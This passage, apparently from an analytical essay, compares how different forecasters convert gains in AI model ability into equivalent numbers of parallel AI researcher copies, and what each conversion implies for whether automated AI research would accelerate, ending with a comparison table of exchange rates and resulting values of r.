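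This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but it covers only gains in quality. When a laboratory uses a discovery to run more copies, those copies are real and face Trammell's limits on parallel work. The model doesn't distinguish between using a discovery to improve quality and using it to run more copies, because it converts both into the same unit.

The defence also requires each extra standard deviation to be worth as much as the last. Davidson suspects that it may be worth more at the top, because nobody else has yet found the ideas that come easily only to the most able researcher. He suggests checking whether, among people, the advantage grows towards the very best.

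### From computation to ability

To apply the argument to AI, a forecaster also needs to know how many standard deviations of ability a model gains from better training. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that with ten times the effective compute, a developer could run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able, measured on the range of ability among people in the same profession.

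Greenblatt bases the figure of 1.2 mostly on exams. GPT-4, which had roughly 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT, 1.2 higher on the American law school admission test and 1.9 higher on an advanced school calculus exam. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models, each with perhaps ten times the effective compute of the one before, also each improved by about one standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests. But exams and contests don't test research, and the published tests of research taste suggest that models improve less evenly at it.

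Human brains give a much higher figure. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on intelligence tests. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 such steps, which would add six standard deviations of intelligence. A model ten times as large would normally also train on ten times as much data, and so use a hundred times the computation. If a tenfold larger brain corresponds to that hundredfold increase, the gain is three standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. Greenblatt puts little weight on this evidence, and the estimate extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes.

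The choice between these figures largely determines what human studies imply about AI. If each tenfold gain in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation is equivalent to tripling headcount, as in Davidson's example, then one doubling of effective compute is equivalent to only about 0.6 doublings of copies. To get the 2.5 that Davidson and Houlden take from human studies, either each tenfold gain would have to add more than five standard deviations, close to the highest estimate from brain size, or each standard deviation would have to be equivalent to far more than a tripling. Studies of human productivity therefore can't support the 2.5 without a separate, very uncertain estimate of how quickly training moves a model through the human range.

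### Davidson's own check

Davidson later used Greenblatt's estimate to check his conversion. His median values implied that ten times the effective compute makes research four times as fast. He then combined Greenblatt's estimate with the AI 2027 survey, which gave a speedup of 6.25 for replacing median researchers with the best. This produced a speedup of only 2.2 for ten times the effective compute, which implies that going from the median researcher to the best takes about 200 times the effective compute. Davidson called the difference between 4 and 2.2 a fairly big discrepancy and said that he might have given too much weight to quality.

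The combined exponent of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use for parallel researchers turns these speedups into exchange rates. If the exchange rate is x, ten times the effective compute multiplies the pace of research by:

10^(0.3x)

The fourfold speedup Davidson had assumed corresponds to an exchange rate of 2.0, and the 2.2-fold speedup from his check corresponds to 1.1. With their other adjustments, progress accelerates only if the speedup is above about 3.2. The assumed speedup is above this threshold, but the one from his check is below it and implies an r of about 0.7.

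Davidson's first version of the check used Kokotajlo and Lifland's smaller figure of 2.5, for replacing a company's actual staff, and gave an even lower speedup of 1.5. At that value, a lab would gain more from doubling the number of copies than from doubling effective compute to build a better model, which he thought was wrong. With the corrected figure, the lab gains slightly more from building the better model.

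The 2.2 may also be too low, because it counts only the gain in ability. In Greenblatt's estimate, the same tenfold increase in effective compute also gives the laboratory three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, the extra copies make research 1.39 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying these by the 2.2 gives a total speedup of about 3.4. This is an exchange rate of 1.8, which puts r slightly above 1.

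A difference that small means little, because the exponent of 0.3 is a guess. Davidson and Houlden allow it to range from 0.15 to 0.6. If it is 0.15, extra researchers help so little that a 2.2-fold speedup equals 2.3 doublings of copies for each doubling of effective compute. If it is 0.6, the same speedup equals only 0.6 doublings. Surveys that ask how much faster research would go always need an exponent to convert the speedup into a number of researchers, whereas experiments that count a weaker model's attempts measure the number of copies directly.

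### Rates near one

Greenblatt also made a conversion that doesn't rely on any gain in ability. In an online *Appendix* on algorithmic improvement and labour, he writes the increase in AI labour as:

(reduction in cost)^0.7 × (increase in speed)^0.3 × (increase in output per token)

The 0.7 is his parallel penalty. He guesses that an advance that doubles the effective compute of a leading model takes as much work as making an existing model about 2.4 times as cheap to run, which is an exponent of 1.25. He also assumes that speed rises with the cube root of the reduction in cost, since smaller models have fewer layers to compute in sequence. If output per token stays the same, labour rises with algorithmic efficiency to the power of:

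1.25 × (0.7 + 0.3/3) = 1.0

Greenblatt says the value of exactly 1 is a coincidence. He raises the exponent to about 1.1 because a developer could put some of the improvement into speed or quality where that works better. These exponents measure labour after the parallel penalty, so dividing them by 0.7 converts them to 1.4 to 1.6 doublings of copies. The result depends mainly on the guess of 1.25. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible, which gives 0.6 to 2.3 doublings of copies.

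Davidson's older estimates gave quality a much larger role. As quoted in the *Appendix*, he estimated an r of 1, 1.5 or 1.6 from efficiency alone and about 3 once he included gains in capability. Including capability raised his probability of a software explosion from 50% to about 85%, which he then lowered to 65% for other reasons. Greenblatt later said an exponent of about 2 was more likely because of Davidson's argument, so their later agreement on a value near 2 is not independent confirmation.

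Other models use an exchange rate of 1 because it simplifies the equations. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, research effort after full automation equals the efficiency of AI systems multiplied by the computation that runs them. Using an r estimated from training efficiency in this equation assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of copies.

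Chan and colleagues state the same assumption and explain why it may be too low. They write that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, gains in capability add more to effective labour than their equation allows. They don't estimate how much more, and a small change would matter. With an exchange rate of 1, their projected tenfold increase in the pace of progress takes about 17 months. With 1.5, it takes less than eight months, and with 0.7, progress gradually slows.

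Davidson also co-wrote that paper, so the two exchange rates don't come from independent teams. The similar values of r don't corroborate the exchange rates either. Davidson and Houlden's adjustments, including the doubling for quality, multiply to about 0.86, so their final r is close to their starting estimate. Chan and colleagues get a similar r by using an exchange rate of 1 and leaving out the downward adjustments.

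### Taste as a multiplier

The AI Futures model of December 2025 calculates research effort by multiplying the amount of experimental work a company can do by its research taste, without converting judgement into headcount. More coders and chips increase the amount of experimental work. With better taste, the company learns more from the same work.

The model's values for taste are based on a survey of AI researchers. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. In the model, an AI system gains a fixed number of standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and this trend continues beyond the best humans until taste approaches an upper limit.

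In the model, AI systems replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs as they improve, and the company's taste is the average across all its researchers. The first systems replace only the weakest researchers, so they change the average very little. One criticism is that an average undervalues the best people, who can choose directions for everyone else. If one person's good idea redirects a hundred colleagues, a company with a few exceptional researchers already gets much of the benefit of their taste, and replacing the rest with AI systems as able as those few adds less than the model predicts.

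Better taste can speed up progress even if the amount of experimental work stays fixed. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(m−β), so taste alone accelerates progress when m is greater than β. This condition doesn't depend on the parallel penalty λ, and a forecaster can apply it without converting gains in taste into a number of researchers. But the forecaster still needs to know β, not just r.

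With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the designers, the condition holds in 38% of simulations. The result depends heavily on how quickly AI taste improves, which the designers estimate from how fast AI systems have passed through the human range in other fields. If ten times the effective compute raised taste by Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations, taste would improve by a factor of only 1.7. Under Davidson and Houlden's adjustments, acceleration requires a factor of 3.2, or about 2.7 standard deviations. The estimates from brain size are high enough for that, but those from exams are too low.

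The AI Futures model also has no fixed rate for converting taste into coders, because extra coders eventually run short of computation for their experiments. The designers think, with 90% confidence, that unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a factor of between 2 and 201. Suppose the true limit is a tenfold speed-up and a company has already reached ninefold. A 20% improvement in taste would raise its speed-up to 10.8, which more coders alone could never achieve. At an earlier stage, when labour and computation matter equally, the company could get the same 20% gain with about twice as many coders. A forecaster who measured the conversion rate at that stage would badly underestimate the value of taste later on.

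### The exchange rates side by side

The table expresses each conversion as the number of doublings of copies equivalent to one doubling of effective compute. The last column multiplies each by 0.6 to apply Davidson and Houlden's other adjustments. For the AI Futures model, the table uses Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations and the combined exponent of 0.3, and counts only taste.

| Conversion | Exchange rate | Evidence behind it | Resulting r |
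|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, taste only | 0.7 | Survey of researchers; Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations | 0.4 |
| Chan and colleagues; Epoch AI | 1 | Simplifying assumption | 0.6 |
| Davidson's check, ability only | 1.1 | AI 2027 survey; Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations | 0.7 |
| Cunningham and colleagues' γ | 1–2 | 2023 trade-offs between training and inference | 0.6–1.2 |
| Greenblatt's *Appendix* | 1.4–1.6 | Guesses about cost and speed | 0.9 |
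| Davidson and Houlden, toy experiments | 1.7 | Probably the 2023 trade-offs or similar studies | 1.0 |
| Davidson's check, with copies and speed | 1.8 | AI 2027 survey; Greenblatt's full estimate | 1.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden, value used | 2 | Toy experiments and human studies | 1.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden, human studies | 2.5 | Human productivity, converted to training computation | 1.5 |

The exchange rates fall on both sides of 1.7, the value needed for acceleration after these adjustments. Counting the rows on each side would be misleading because many share evidence. Three rows depend on Greenblatt's estimate of how much a tenfold gain in effective compute adds. The range from γ and the figure from toy experiments probably rest on the same kind of machine-learning studies, and the value of 2 combines two other rows. None of the conversions is based on directly comparing a better model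 with more copies of a worse one doing AI research.

The threshold of 1.7 is at least as uncertain as the exchange rates. Without any of Davidson and Houlden's other adjustments, an r of 1.4 would require an exchange rate of only about 0.7, and every row would meet or exceed that. Their reduction for experiments may also be too large for gains in quality. They apply the factor of 0.75 to the whole of r, including the part that comes from more able models. But if better researchers learn more from each experiment, as in the AI Futures model, a fixed supply of chips limits them less than it limits extra copies, and the 0.75 factor understates the return to quality.
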